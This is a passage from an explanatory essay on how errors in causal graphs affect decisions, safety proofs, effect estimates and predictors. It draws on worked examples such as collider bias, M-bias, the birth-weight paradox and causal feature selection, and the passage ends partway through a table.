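where τ is the variance of the shock to inflation divided by the variance of the shock to employment, and λ is the extent to which expecting inflation cancels its effect on employment.

If expectations make no difference (λ = 0) and the two shocks are equally variable (τ = 1), the forecast is half of what it should be. The forecasters estimate inflation from money growth and employment together, and employment gets half the weight because it carries information about inflation. They then average over employment as if it were unrelated to money growth, which removes that half of the prediction. But if only *unexpected* inflation affects employment (λ = 1), the forecast removes the link between money growth and employment, so treating the two as unrelated gives the correct forecast. Spiegler concludes that a reversed arrow can do less harm to a decision-maker than to an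 outside observer, who has no such effect on the data.

Experience may not expose whatever error remains. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* shows that a wrong model can survive a comparison with the correct one even after an infinite amount of data. A wrong model is more likely to survive if it predicts accurately in the equilibrium it creates. The dieter's graph predicts that 80% of people who take the supplement are healthy, but only 50% are. The fitted model in which chess improves maths predicts exactly what happens in equilibrium, where half of chess players are good at maths and no other children are.

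A small error in the model can also cause a large error in belief. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) studies an agent that learns from data it can't influence and can blame bad results on either itself or its circumstances. In one example, the set of best-fitting explanations is the same however wrong the model is, but an arbitrarily small error makes blaming circumstances less robust, and the agent's long-run belief changes abruptly.

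### Does a robust agent need the right graph?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough family of distribution shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that determine its utility. Regret is the expected utility an agent gives up compared with the best possible policy for its environment. One can recover the graph and its probabilities exactly from the choices of an agent with zero regret. If regret is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities are slightly off and weak arrows may be missing.

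The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The shifts include interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, and random mixtures of interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred and can adapt its policy to it.
- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its utility. This fits a classifier or a forecaster much better than a robot.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
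- The result holds for almost all environments, leaving out exceptional cases in which probabilities cancel exactly.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its guess. In the earlier breathlessness example, an agent might get a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a person has bronchitis. It knows only that an experimenter has given the person bronchitis with probability m and has otherwise made them a non-smoker. If p is the probability of bronchitis among non-smokers, the agent should start guessing "yes" when m + (1 − m)p passes one half. An agent that switches at m = 2/7 is therefore acting as if p were 30%. A similar experiment with smokers gives 60%, and the difference reveals the arrow from smoking to bronchitis.

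If that arrow is forbidden, the agent has only the 45% average to use for everyone. In the original population it guesses "no" and is right 55% of the time, the best possible without knowing who smokes. If everyone takes up smoking, it still guesses "no" but is right 40% of the time, while guessing "yes" would be right 60% of the time. Retraining on the new population would correct the average, but the theorem is about what the agent does before it has any new data.

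So if a designer keeps an agent from learning the right graph, and the missing knowledge matters to the agent's utility, the agent will do badly under some shift. The designer can't tell from the theorem which shift that is or whether it will ever happen. If the agent does well under all of the shifts, the constraint has failed, because the forbidden causal knowledge can be recovered from the agent's behavior.

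Ambuehl and colleagues take the theorem to mean that near-optimal decisions often require a causal model. That is fair for an agent that must handle many environments, but an agent in one fixed environment doesn't need one. Dieter's Dilemma shows why the assumption about policies matters. Never taking the supplement is the best policy however common the disease is, so an agent with a built-in rule against supplements has zero regret without knowing what causes what.

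A later paper by Richens and colleagues, *General Agents Need World Models* (2025), drops the assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. It considers agents that pursue many different goals, some requiring long sequences of steps, in a single environment that they can fully observe. An agent that reliably achieves such goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and the longer the goals it can achieve, the more accurate those predictions must be. This causal knowledge is weaker, because an agent can predict the effects of its own actions without knowing how the other variables affect one another. It may therefore still fail when something else in the environment changes.

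### What is a safety proof worth inside the wrong model?

Some researchers want to go beyond testing and prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. People can check the proof without understanding the system's inner workings.

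The last condition, "according to the world model", means that a policy can pass verification and still violate the specification in reality. Suppose the world model is the dieter's graph, fitted when a quarter of people take the supplement, and the specification requires that no more than 25% of people have the disease. The verifier checks a policy of giving everyone the supplement. In the model, 80% of people who take it are healthy, so the predicted disease rate is 20% and the policy passes. Every step of the proof is valid, but when the policy is carried out, 50% of people have the disease.

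Refitting the model only partly helps. Once nearly everyone takes the supplement, the refitted model correctly predicts a 50% disease rate for people who take it, but it also predicts 75% for anyone who stops. The policy would no longer pass verification, yet the same calculation would predict that ending it makes things worse.

If the world model's probabilities for any event are off by at most ε, a safety margin of ε can absorb the error, because a proven failure rate of δ then means a true failure rate of at most δ + ε. But ε has to cover the situation that the new policy creates, and historical data may contain very little information about that. In the original chess data, the belief that chess improves maths had an error of zero, so a margin based on past accuracy would also have been zero. Acting on that belief produced an error of 80 percentage points.

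Dalrymple and colleagues know that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. They want models that represent their own uncertainty, and they suggest monitoring a system in use and switching it to a safer mode if observations contradict the model. Monitoring would catch the supplement policy only after it had started doing harm, which may be soon enough if the harm builds up slowly, but not if it is immediate and irreversible.

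Andrew Dickson is more pessimistic in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs give strong guarantees about symbolic systems, not about the physical world, and that nobody has models of biology or society detailed enough to cover the threats people most want to rule out. This objection is much weaker where engineers understand the causal structure well and can test it by intervening, as they can with many machines. In those cases, a proof can rule out a whole class of failures that testing might miss. When a policy acts on people's health or beliefs, the causal graph is usually the part most in doubt, and the proof assumes it is correct.

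## Which errors in a causal graph bias an estimated effect most?

The question epidemiologists and econometricians ask most often is how much a treatment or exposure X changes an outcome Y, judging from observational data alone. They have worked out which errors in a causal graph would bias the answer most. They usually estimate the effect with a regression, and use the graph to choose which other variables to control for. Controlling for a variable (or adjusting for it) means holding it fixed, either by adding it to the regression or by comparing only people who share the same value.

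### Leaving out a confounder

Suppose Y depends on X and on a confounder Z:

Y = αX + βZ + ε

Here α is the true effect of X, and ε is noise unrelated to X or Z. An analyst whose graph lacks Z regresses Y on X alone. To see what comes out, split Z into a part that X predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with X, so that Z = δX + r. Substituting gives

Y = (α + βδ)X + (βr + ε)

Nothing in the second bracket correlates with X, so the regression returns α + βδ instead of α. The omitted-variable bias, βδ, is the missing variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the slope from regressing the missing variable on the treatment. The bias is zero if either factor is zero, and more data doesn't reduce it. For example, if healthier people are more likely to take a drug, both factors are positive and the drug looks better than it is.

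### Other errors on the same scale

To compare this error with others, give every variable a variance of 1 and every arrow a strength of 0.5, and let X have no effect on Y. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, shows how to read the resulting biases off the diagram, using a rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright devised in 1921. The correlation between two variables is a sum over the paths that join them without passing through a collider, and each path contributes the product of its arrow strengths. If the analyst controls for Z, the estimated effect of X is

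(r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / (1 − r_XZ²)

where r_XY is the correlation between X and Y, and so on. The numerator subtracts the association that runs through Z. The denominator is the share of X's variance that remains once Z is fixed.

If the graph omits a confounder Z (X ← Z → Y), the correlation between X and Y is 0.5 × 0.5, so the analyst reports an effect of 0.25. Controlling for Z gives (0.25 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0, the true effect.

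With a direct collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are uncorrelated. Controlling for Z still subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.75, which gives an estimate of −0.33. For example, suppose that men and women are equally qualified on average, and that employers pay more for qualifications and also pay men more. Among people who earn the same, the men will be less qualified on average, because being male raised their pay. An analyst who controls for salary will estimate that being male lowers qualifications by 0.33.

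The graph X ← U → Z ← W → Y, where U and W are hidden, forms an M when U and W are drawn at the top. Z has a correlation of 0.25 with both X and Y, so controlling for Z gives an estimated effect of X on Y of −0.0625/0.9375, or about −0.07.

| Error | True structure | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the arrow between X and Y backwards | Y → X | 0 | 0.50 |
| Controlling for a direct collider | X → Z ← Y | 0 | −0.33 |
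| Controlling for an instrument while a confounder is hidden | Z → X ← U → Y | 0 | 0.33 |
| Omitting a confounder | X ← Z → Y | 0 | 0.25 |
| Controlling for an effect of X that shares a hidden cause with Y | X → Z ← U → Y | 0 | −0.17 |
| Controlling for the middle of an M | X ← U → Z ← W → Y | 0 | −0.07 |
| Controlling for a mediator | X → Z → Y | 0.25 | 0 |

This ranking depends mostly on how many arrows a false association travels along. Its size is 0.5 after one arrow, and each further arrow halves it. Controlling for a variable that correlates with X also inflates the result somewhat, so a direct collider causes slightly more bias here than an omitted confounder. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, describe the same order for colliders in epidemiology, with direct colliders causing bias comparable to confounding and M-shaped graphs causing the least.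 But arrows in real graphs differ in strength, and an M-shaped graph with strong arrows can easily cause more bias than a weak confounder.

An instrument Z is a variable that affects X and has no other connection to Y, such as a lottery that decides who is offered a treatment. In the table's example, the hidden confounder U causes a bias of 0.25 if the analyst doesn't control for Z. Z supplies a quarter of the variation in X, all of it unrelated to U. Controlling for Z removes that quarter, so U accounts for a larger share of what remains, and the bias grows to 0.25/0.75. Pearl points out that analysts can't use the observed correlations to tell an instrument from a confounder when U is hidden, and that an instrument's strong link to X makes it look like a good variable to control for. If Z also affects Y directly, controlling for it also removes the confounding that Z causes. With every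 other arrow at 0.5, controlling for Z reduces the total bias once the direct effect exceeds about 0.17.

Controlling for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. This is appropriate for estimating what X does apart from that route, but not for deciding whether to change X. Controlling for a rough proxy of the mediator also removes some of the effect. If the proxy is an effect of the mediator, again with strength 0.5, the estimate in the last row of the table is 0.20 instead of 0.25. Similarly, controlling for a rough proxy of a *confounder* removes only some of the bias, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20. A model that uses reported family history in place of actual family history has this problem.

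### Can the data show which way the arrows point?

A reversed arrow can turn a confounder into a collider or a mediator, and the data may not show it. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built four datasets of 100 rows to teach this to students. In all four, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X, a third variable Z correlates with X at 0.7, and the scatterplots of X and Y look alike.

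| Role of Z | Estimate without Z | Estimate controlling for Z | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Middle of an M | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

(The 0.55 seems to be an accident of the sample. The equations that generated the collider data imply 0.41 with unlimited rows.)

The collider and the confounder have the same correlation with Y, about 0.8. An analyst who controls for Z in both datasets gets nearly the same estimate from each, but the estimate is correct only in the dataset where Z is the confounder.

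Larger graphs make predictions that data can contradict, but testing them is also risky. In *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models*, Kelter (2022) simulated data from simple linear graphs with confounders and colliders, then tested the true graph against the data. The tests had a substantial chance of rejecting the true graph, and an analyst who changes it in response can end up with a badly biased effect estimate.

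### Colliders that decide who is in the data

Analysts often condition on a collider without putting it in any regression, because their dataset contains only people with a certain value of it, such as hospital patients or survivors. How much this matters depends on how the two causes combine. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, model the chance of being selected as

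log P(selected) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

If Y is binary, selection multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y by exp(δ₃). So if X and Y each multiply the chance of selection by a fixed factor, whatever the value of the other, δ₃ is zero and the odds ratio comes out right. (The risk ratio can still be wrong.)

The breathlessness example is far from that case. Either disease alone makes breathlessness likely, so having both adds little. The chance of breathlessness is 0.9 with both diseases, 0.1 with neither, and 0.8 or 0.7 with only one, so exp(δ₃) = (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.16. The odds ratio between the two diseases is therefore about 0.16 among breathless smokers, compared with 1 among all smokers.

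The same result matters for a common correction, which weights each person by the inverse of their estimated chance of selection. Gkatzionis and colleagues note that people often estimate that chance with a simple logistic model that leaves out interaction terms, even though the interactions determine the bias.

### The birth-weight paradox

American babies born to smokers in 1991 were more likely to be underweight and to die in infancy. But among underweight babies, those born to smokers died at 0.79 times the rate of the others. Jacob Yerushalmy had found this pattern decades earlier. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* (2017), smokers' babies die at the higher rate above about 3,000 grams, and similar crossovers appear between twins and single babies, and between babies of mothers with and without high blood pressure.

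Smoking may seem to protect small babies only because birth weight is a collider. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (2017) quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's explanation. A smoker's baby may be small because of the smoking. If the mother doesn't smoke, something else must have made the baby small, possibly a birth defect or malnutrition, either of which is much more dangerous than smoking.

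This can hide a real harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 100 babies in every 10,000 have a serious defect that makes them small, whether or not the mother smokes. Another 500 are small for harmless reasons if the mother doesn't smoke, and 1,200 if she does. Among non-smokers' small babies, 40% of those with the defect die, and 1% of those without it. Smoking raises both risks by half, to 60% and 1.5%. Then 45 of the non-smokers' 600 small babies die (7.5%), compared with 78 of the smokers' 1,300 (6%). Comparing only small babies therefore makes smoking look protective, even though it raises the risk of death both for babies with the defect and for those without it.

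This shows only that a collider *could* produce the paradox. Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, tried to remove a closely related paradox from the records of 203,990 American births. Preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, seems to protect babies once one accounts for its tendency to cause premature birth, with a risk ratio for death of 0.60. The apparent protection persisted when they also accounted for three complications that could affect both prematurity and death. They calculated that a hidden common cause would have to influence mortality strongly to explain it. Birth defects might well do so, but nobody has shown this in these data.

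### Malaria and prostate cancer

G6PD deficiency is an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes red blood cells break down more easily during malaria. Clarke, Rockett and colleagues (2017), in *Characterisation of the opposing effects of G6PD deficiency*, reported that the deficiency raised the risk of severe malarial anaemia and lowered the risk of cerebral malaria, in which the patient falls into a coma (odds ratio 0.82 among males). They proposed that this trade-off helps to keep the deficiency common.

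Watson, Leopold and colleagues (2019), in *Collider bias and the apparent protective effect of glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency*, traced the result to the definition of a case. The analysis counted patients as cerebral cases only if they did not also have severe anaemia, which excluded the 12% of patients who had both. Since the deficiency causes anaemia, the exclusion removed a larger share of deficient patients from the cerebral group. Watson and colleagues simulated a million patients in whom the deficiency had no effect on cerebral malaria. When the simulation included the reported effect on anaemia, about 33% of deficient patients had severe anaemia, compared with 22% of the others, so the exclusion left 67% of the deficient cerebral cases and 78% of the other cerebral cases. The simulated odds ratio was 0.87, well inside the original confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.98.

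The collider alone can therefore account for nearly all of the apparent protection. Watson and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the deficiency has no effect. *Protective effect of Mediterranean-type glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency against Plasmodium vivax malaria* (2021) favors another explanation, that moderate anaemia which comes on quickly may itself protect against cerebral malaria.

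A similar check in prostate cancer gave the opposite result. Heavier men are less likely to be diagnosed with localized prostate cancer but, once diagnosed, more likely to die of it. Diagnosis is a collider if some unmeasured factor, perhaps genetic, affects both diagnosis and death. Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025), in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, simulated populations of 500,000 men to see how much of the higher risk of death this could explain. In ten scenarios that they considered plausible, the bias in the odds ratio was generally under 4% and at most 7.8%. The observed increase in the risk of death was 18% for every five points of body mass index.

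The bias was small because body weight has only a slight effect on diagnosis. Studying only diagnosed men created almost no correlation (under 0.04) between weight and the hidden factor, even when that factor was very powerful. Substantial bias required either strong links along the whole path or a strong interaction between weight and the hidden factor. With strong interactions, the bias ranged from −42% to +26%.

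When Stocks and colleagues made the hidden factor an ordinary confounder of weight and death, the bias in one scenario rose from about 3% to 240%. The comparison makes collider bias look milder, because it links the hidden factor to weight much more closely than selection had. That difference is realistic, though, since a confounder can be closely linked to the exposure for many reasons, while collider bias depends on the link that selection creates. Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, reached a similar conclusion about the better-known finding that obese people with heart disease or diabetes seem to live longer.

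### The dispute over M-bias

Many statisticians, including Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum, advise controlling for every variable measured before the treatment. They reason that accounting for more of people's prior differences makes it more plausible that any remaining differences between the treated and untreated are unrelated to the outcome. Judea Pearl and others who work with causal graphs reply that a variable can precede the treatment and still be a collider, as the middle variable of an M is. Suzuki and colleagues explain that, by the traditional criteria, a confounder correlates with the exposure, correlates with the outcome among unexposed people, and lies off the causal path between them. The middle variable of an M can meet all three criteria, so an analyst who relies on them can mistake it for a confounder.

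Pearl's example was seat-belt use in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Seat-belt use could reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which also affects smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which also affects cancer risk. If these attitudes are independent, controlling for seat-belt use creates a false link between smoking and cancer.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out how large the false link would be. For an exact M with arrow strengths a, b, c and d, the bias is

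−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

With all four strengths at 0.2, this is −0.0016. At 0.5 it is −0.07, as before. At 0.71, the largest value the variances allow when all four are equal, it is −0.33.

Ding and Miratrix then relaxed the assumptions that make the graph an exact M. If the two hidden causes are correlated, they confound X and Y, so leaving Z out also biases the estimate. With every arrow at 0.5, their formulas imply that controlling for Z becomes the better choice once the correlation exceeds about 0.18. If Z also affects X and Y directly, the M becomes what Pearl calls a butterfly. With every arrow at 0.5, the bias is then 0.50 without controlling for Z and −0.14 with it. They compared the two choices over the whole range of possible arrow strengths in two versions of the butterfly, with most of the strengths set equal. Controlling for Z gave the smaller bias in 75% of the range in one version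 and 71% in the other. They point out that in the seat-belt example, attitudes to health surely affect smoking too, and that alone favors controlling for seat-belt use.

M-bias was mostly small in other simulations too. Ding and Miratrix cite a study in which Liu and colleagues simulated 178 scenarios based on a drug-safety question and found little M-bias in most of them unless Z was very strongly associated with the hidden causes. Banack and colleagues report that Flanders and Ye found typical M-bias to be below 5%, rising to 10–25% when causes interact or are very common.

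Simulations also support the graph side. In the M-shaped dataset of D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues, where one hidden cause almost completely determines Z, controlling for Z makes the estimate 12% too low. Pearl's formulas show that the bias grows fastest as Z becomes a near-perfect predictor of X, which is when a conventional analyst would most want to control for Z.

Rubin's side has the stronger practical argument on M-bias, because an exact M requires several arrows to be completely absent, which is rarely believable in the social sciences. However, the 71% and 75% are shares of a range of arrow strengths, and they don't measure how often each combination occurs in real life. The advice to control for everything measured before treatment also covers instruments, and Pearl's warning is right about those. Controlling for a true instrument never reduces the bias from a hidden confounder,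 and controlling for a strong one can increase it a great deal.

### An extra arrow is not an extra control

Vowels and colleagues advised people to draw more arrows when in doubt. That advice doesn't imply that people should also add more control variables or input features.

Suppose a graph contains every common cause of its variables, and all of them are measured. Controlling for the parents of X is then enough to estimate the effect of X on Y, because every non-causal path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X goes through one of those parents. If the graph also has a false arrow into X from some earlier variable, the analyst controls for one variable too many, but the true parents are still in the regression and still block those paths. This holds even when the extra variable is Z, the middle of an M. M-bias occurs only when a true parent of X is missing, so if U is measured,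 an analyst who controls for both U and Z gets the correct answer of zero.

The extra arrow makes the estimate less precise. If the unnecessary control is a cause of X with strength 0.5, the standard error rises by about 15%, which a third more data would offset. But some unnecessary controls help. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) goes through the possible graphs one by one and shows that controlling for a variable that affects only Y improves precision without causing bias. If that variable's effect has a strength of 0.5, controlling for it cuts the standard error by about 13%.

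An analyst who adds a control variable without consulting a graph can effectively reverse an arrow without noticing, because any column in the dataset can go into a regression. A regression of Y on X and Z treats Z as a parent of Y, even if Z is really an effect of Y. An analyst who had drawn Y → Z would have noticed the error, because adding Z → Y would create a loop.

Predictive accuracy does not reveal the mistake. In the direct-collider example, X alone explains none of the variation in Y, while X and Z together explain a third of it, so any procedure that selects features by how well they predict will include the collider, Z. Including it is harmless if the model only has to predict Y in the same population and Z is available at the time. The error matters when somebody changes X in the model, holds the other inputs fixed and takes the change in the output for the effect of X, whether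 the model is a neural network or a regression.

Controlling only for variables measured before the treatment prevents some of these errors. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues made a second version of their four datasets that measures each variable at two points in time. Controlling only for the pre-treatment value of Z gives the right total effect for the collider, the confounder and the mediator, but not for the M-bias dataset, where the estimate is still 0.88. The rule is a little stricter than necessary, because some variables that come after the treatment are harmless, such as a side effect with no other connection to the outcome. It also doesn't identify instruments, which requires knowing how people came to receive the treatment. If several graphs remain plausible, a set of controls that is valid under all of them is safer than a longer list.

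## How do predictors perform under wrong or partial causal constraints?

Controlling for a collider biases an effect estimate, but the same collider can be an excellent predictor. So a wrong graph doesn't necessarily hurt a model used only for prediction. In simulations, the correct graph usually improves prediction, and one with errors often worsens it. The largest study on real data found that choosing features by their causal role didn't improve prediction.

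### Damaging a known graph

In 2022, Rabaey and colleagues took the Asia network, whose true graph they knew, and trained a small neural network to predict any of its variables from any of the others. They added a penalty for breaking the conditional independences that the graph implies. If the graph makes X independent of Y given a set of variables A, the penalty is

(1/n) Σⱼ ( p̂(X = xⱼ | A = a, Y = y) − p̂(X = xⱼ | A = a, Y = y′) )²

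Here p̂ is the network's predicted probability, n is the number of values X can take, and y and y′ are two different values of Y. The penalty is zero if changing Y doesn't change the prediction for X. The true graph implies 191 such independences, and training draws from them at random.

The penalty improved predictions when the graph was correct, most visibly for rare combinations of symptoms and causes. On small training sets, the penalized neural network even beat a Bayesian network that had the correct graph, when every combination counted equally. Rabaey and colleagues then removed or added one random arrow and retrained on 100 samples. Removing an arrow made both networks' results less stable from one training set to the next, while adding one did no visible harm.

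The difference arises from the penalty used in training, because removing an arrow can make it enforce false independences, while adding one can only reduce the number of independences it enforces. The test was small, with 25 runs per model on a seven-variable network, but its results agree with the theory that no amount of data can compensate for a missing arrow.

In 2019, by contrast, Kyono and van der Schaar found that the true graph with some arrows deleted still helped them choose more robust networks than validation error did. Their method uses a graph to choose among trained networks that have all learned from every input, so a missing arrow is less serious. They also built "imposter" graphs by adding or reversing arrows into the target variable. The more arrows differed from the truth, the worse the chosen networks did on shifted data. Because the experiment mixed added and reversed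 arrows, we can't tell from it whether added arrows alone did any harm.

A graph can also give a variable the wrong role. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a classifier called deep CAMA, which predicts an outcome y from its parents (a), its direct effects or children (x), and the children's other causes, called co-parents (c). It works backward from the effects by Bayes' rule:

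p(y | a, x, c) ∝ p(y | a) × p(x | y, c)

If a new setting shifts the co-parents, p(x | y, c) stays the same and the prediction remains correct. In simulations with such shifts, an ordinary network, which takes in all the variables together, became far less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then mislabeled some children as co-parents. Suppose a disease causes both fever and a rash, but the graph lists fever as another cause of the rash instead of an effect of the disease. The formula then leaves out how common fever is among people with the disease, so the classifier loses the direct evidence that fever provides. In their test, this mistake lowered accuracy, but deep CAMA stayed more robust than the ordinary network unless the mislabeling was severe.

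Lagemann, Lagemann and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning of Causal Structures in High Dimensions*, trained a network to predict causal links instead of outcomes. It learns from pairs of variables with a known causal relationship, such as genes that biologists have tested, and then classifies the remaining pairs. The network still did reasonably well when the researchers mislabeled 10% of the known pairs. These pairs are training examples, so the correct 90% can compensate for the mislabeled ones, whereas nothing compensates for a wrong entry in a hard mask.

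### Corruption tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly match what Rabaey and colleagues found. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which tests a method for explaining predictions, reports that removing or reversing arrows did substantial harm, while adding false arrows did almost none. A network can learn to ignore an unnecessary parent, but *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) reports that it needs enough interventions on that parent to do so.

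The damage from missing or wrong arrows varies widely. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning questions, a model given the true graph answered 85.0% of questions correctly, and deleting one arrow lowered its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) describes a model that uses a network of known biological relationships to predict how cells respond to genetic changes. Replacing half of the network's links with random ones lowered the share of variance the model explained from 0.945 to 0.927 for single genetic changes. This surprisingly small loss suggests that the model got most of its accuracy from the data.

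A predictor can lose little or no accuracy when its causal graph is missing an arrow. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) tests models of traffic scenes with signals, cars and pedestrians. A model whose graph had no arrow from signals to pedestrians was about as accurate as one with the true graph. This would be expected if the model's other inputs already carried the same information.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests models that pass their predictions through a graph of concepts. Their accuracy remained stable even when the researchers flipped, added or removed many of the graph's arrows. This is to be expected, because the architecture can in theory approximate the correct final answer whatever the graph is. The stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the damaged graph would give the right answer about an intervention.

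Leaving a causal arrow's direction open is usually safer than guessing it. Reuter and colleagues give an example in which a treatment T raises an outcome Y by 0.25 per unit, but which causes the other can't be determined from the data. Without information about direction, their model weights both possibilities equally and predicts an average effect of 0.125, half the true size, with a wide spread that reflects the uncertainty about direction. With the correct arrow, it predicts 0.25. A model that accepted the reversed arrow would confidently predict an effect of zero.

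### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

Nobody knows the true causal graph of most real datasets, so experts have to judge which features are causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether such judgments make models more robust, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, such as different states or groups of people, so Nastl and Hardt could train a model in some and test it in another.

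They sorted the features of every task with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, the sorting looked like this:

| Group | Rule | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | education, sex, marital status, former smoking |
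| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them | obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | high blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted trees (a standard method for tables of data), several neural networks and methods designed for robustness. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the familiar domains and the new one. Models that used only the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last.

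In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy when moved to a new domain than models with only causal features. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital mortality, where the model had little accuracy to lose because it predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the familiar domains and sometimes extremely badly in the new one. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

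Mistakes in sorting features by causal status don't seem to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set. The exception was in a task that asks whether a student will answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't support selecting only causal features.

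Algorithms that look for causes in the data did no better. They often found none, and one listed how many weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Methods that penalize relationships that vary between domains also failed to beat the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the researchers could run them.

The result for the strictly causal features is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose them so cautiously that only 4 of 25 features qualified for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, models with so few features often did little more than predict the majority outcome. The arguably causal features are a fairer test, and they underperformed by much less.

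In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reran eight of the tasks and averaged over random training settings instead of choosing the best ones. In new domains, boosted trees reached 69.9% accuracy with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A plain neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). On these tasks, using only the arguably causal features made little difference to accuracy, but it didn't bring the robustness that people wanted from causal selection.

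### The theorem in favor of causal features

The hope for robustness has a mathematical basis. Suppose that a function f with parameters θ predicts Y from features X, and that ℓ measures the error. Let 𝒬 be the set of all distributions that interventions on the features could produce. The true causal parameters then satisfy

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ ℓ(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error. Interventions can change a feature by any amount, so a predictor that relies on an effect of Y, or on any other feature that correlates with Y without causing it, can be wrong by any amount. Interventions on the features don't change how Y responds to its causes, so the causal predictor's error stays the same.

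The result assumes that the features include every parent of Y and that the new domain differs from the old one only through interventions on the features, so the process producing Y stays the same. The guarantee concerns the worst case, which may be much worse than any domain the model will meet.

The breathlessness example shows how much the last point matters. Among smokers without lung cancer, 60% have bronchitis. Breathlessness affects 80% of those with bronchitis and 10% of those without. One model predicts bronchitis from its effect, breathlessness. Another uses only its causes, so it predicts "yes" for all these smokers. Suppose some of them start taking a drug that stops breathlessness but doesn't affect bronchitis.

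| Share taking the drug | Accuracy using breathlessness | Accuracy using only causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 60% |
| 25% | 73% | 60% |
| 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% |

The causal model does better in the worst case, 60% against 40%. But it becomes the better choice only when more than half of the smokers take the drug. Nastl and Hardt also found in their own simulations that causal features perform better only after a strong shift.

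Nastl and Hardt conclude that real tabular datasets rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. Surveys and hospital records leave out many causes. The process that produces the outcome can also differ between domains. For example, each American state has its own eligibility rules for food stamps. They add that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less so in California. When a cause's effect varies from place to place, even a perfect list of causes does not ensure that a predictor will work in a new place.

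They also suggest a reason why using all the features works. If one domain is a reweighted version of another, the best classifier for the first is also the best for the second, and a good model with all the features comes close to it. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, so that some kinds of people are more common in one domain but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both. If the weights also depend on the outcome, the argument can fail, unless the features determine the outcome completely.

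### Hidden confounders and useful proxies

Reweighting explains why non-causal features needn't hurt performance. Reddy and colleagues propose that these features help because hidden confounders differ between domains and the features carry information about those confounders.

For example, let a hidden variable U affect both a feature X and the outcome Y, and let W be a rough measurement of U that has no effect on Y:

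X = U + noise
Y = X + U + noise
W = U + noise

In the training data, U has mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in X has variance 1 and the noise in W has variance 0.25. In the new domain, the mean of U rises to 3, so X averages 3 and Y averages 6.

| Predictor | Formula | Average prediction in the new domain | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causal effect of X | X | 3.0 | 3.0 |
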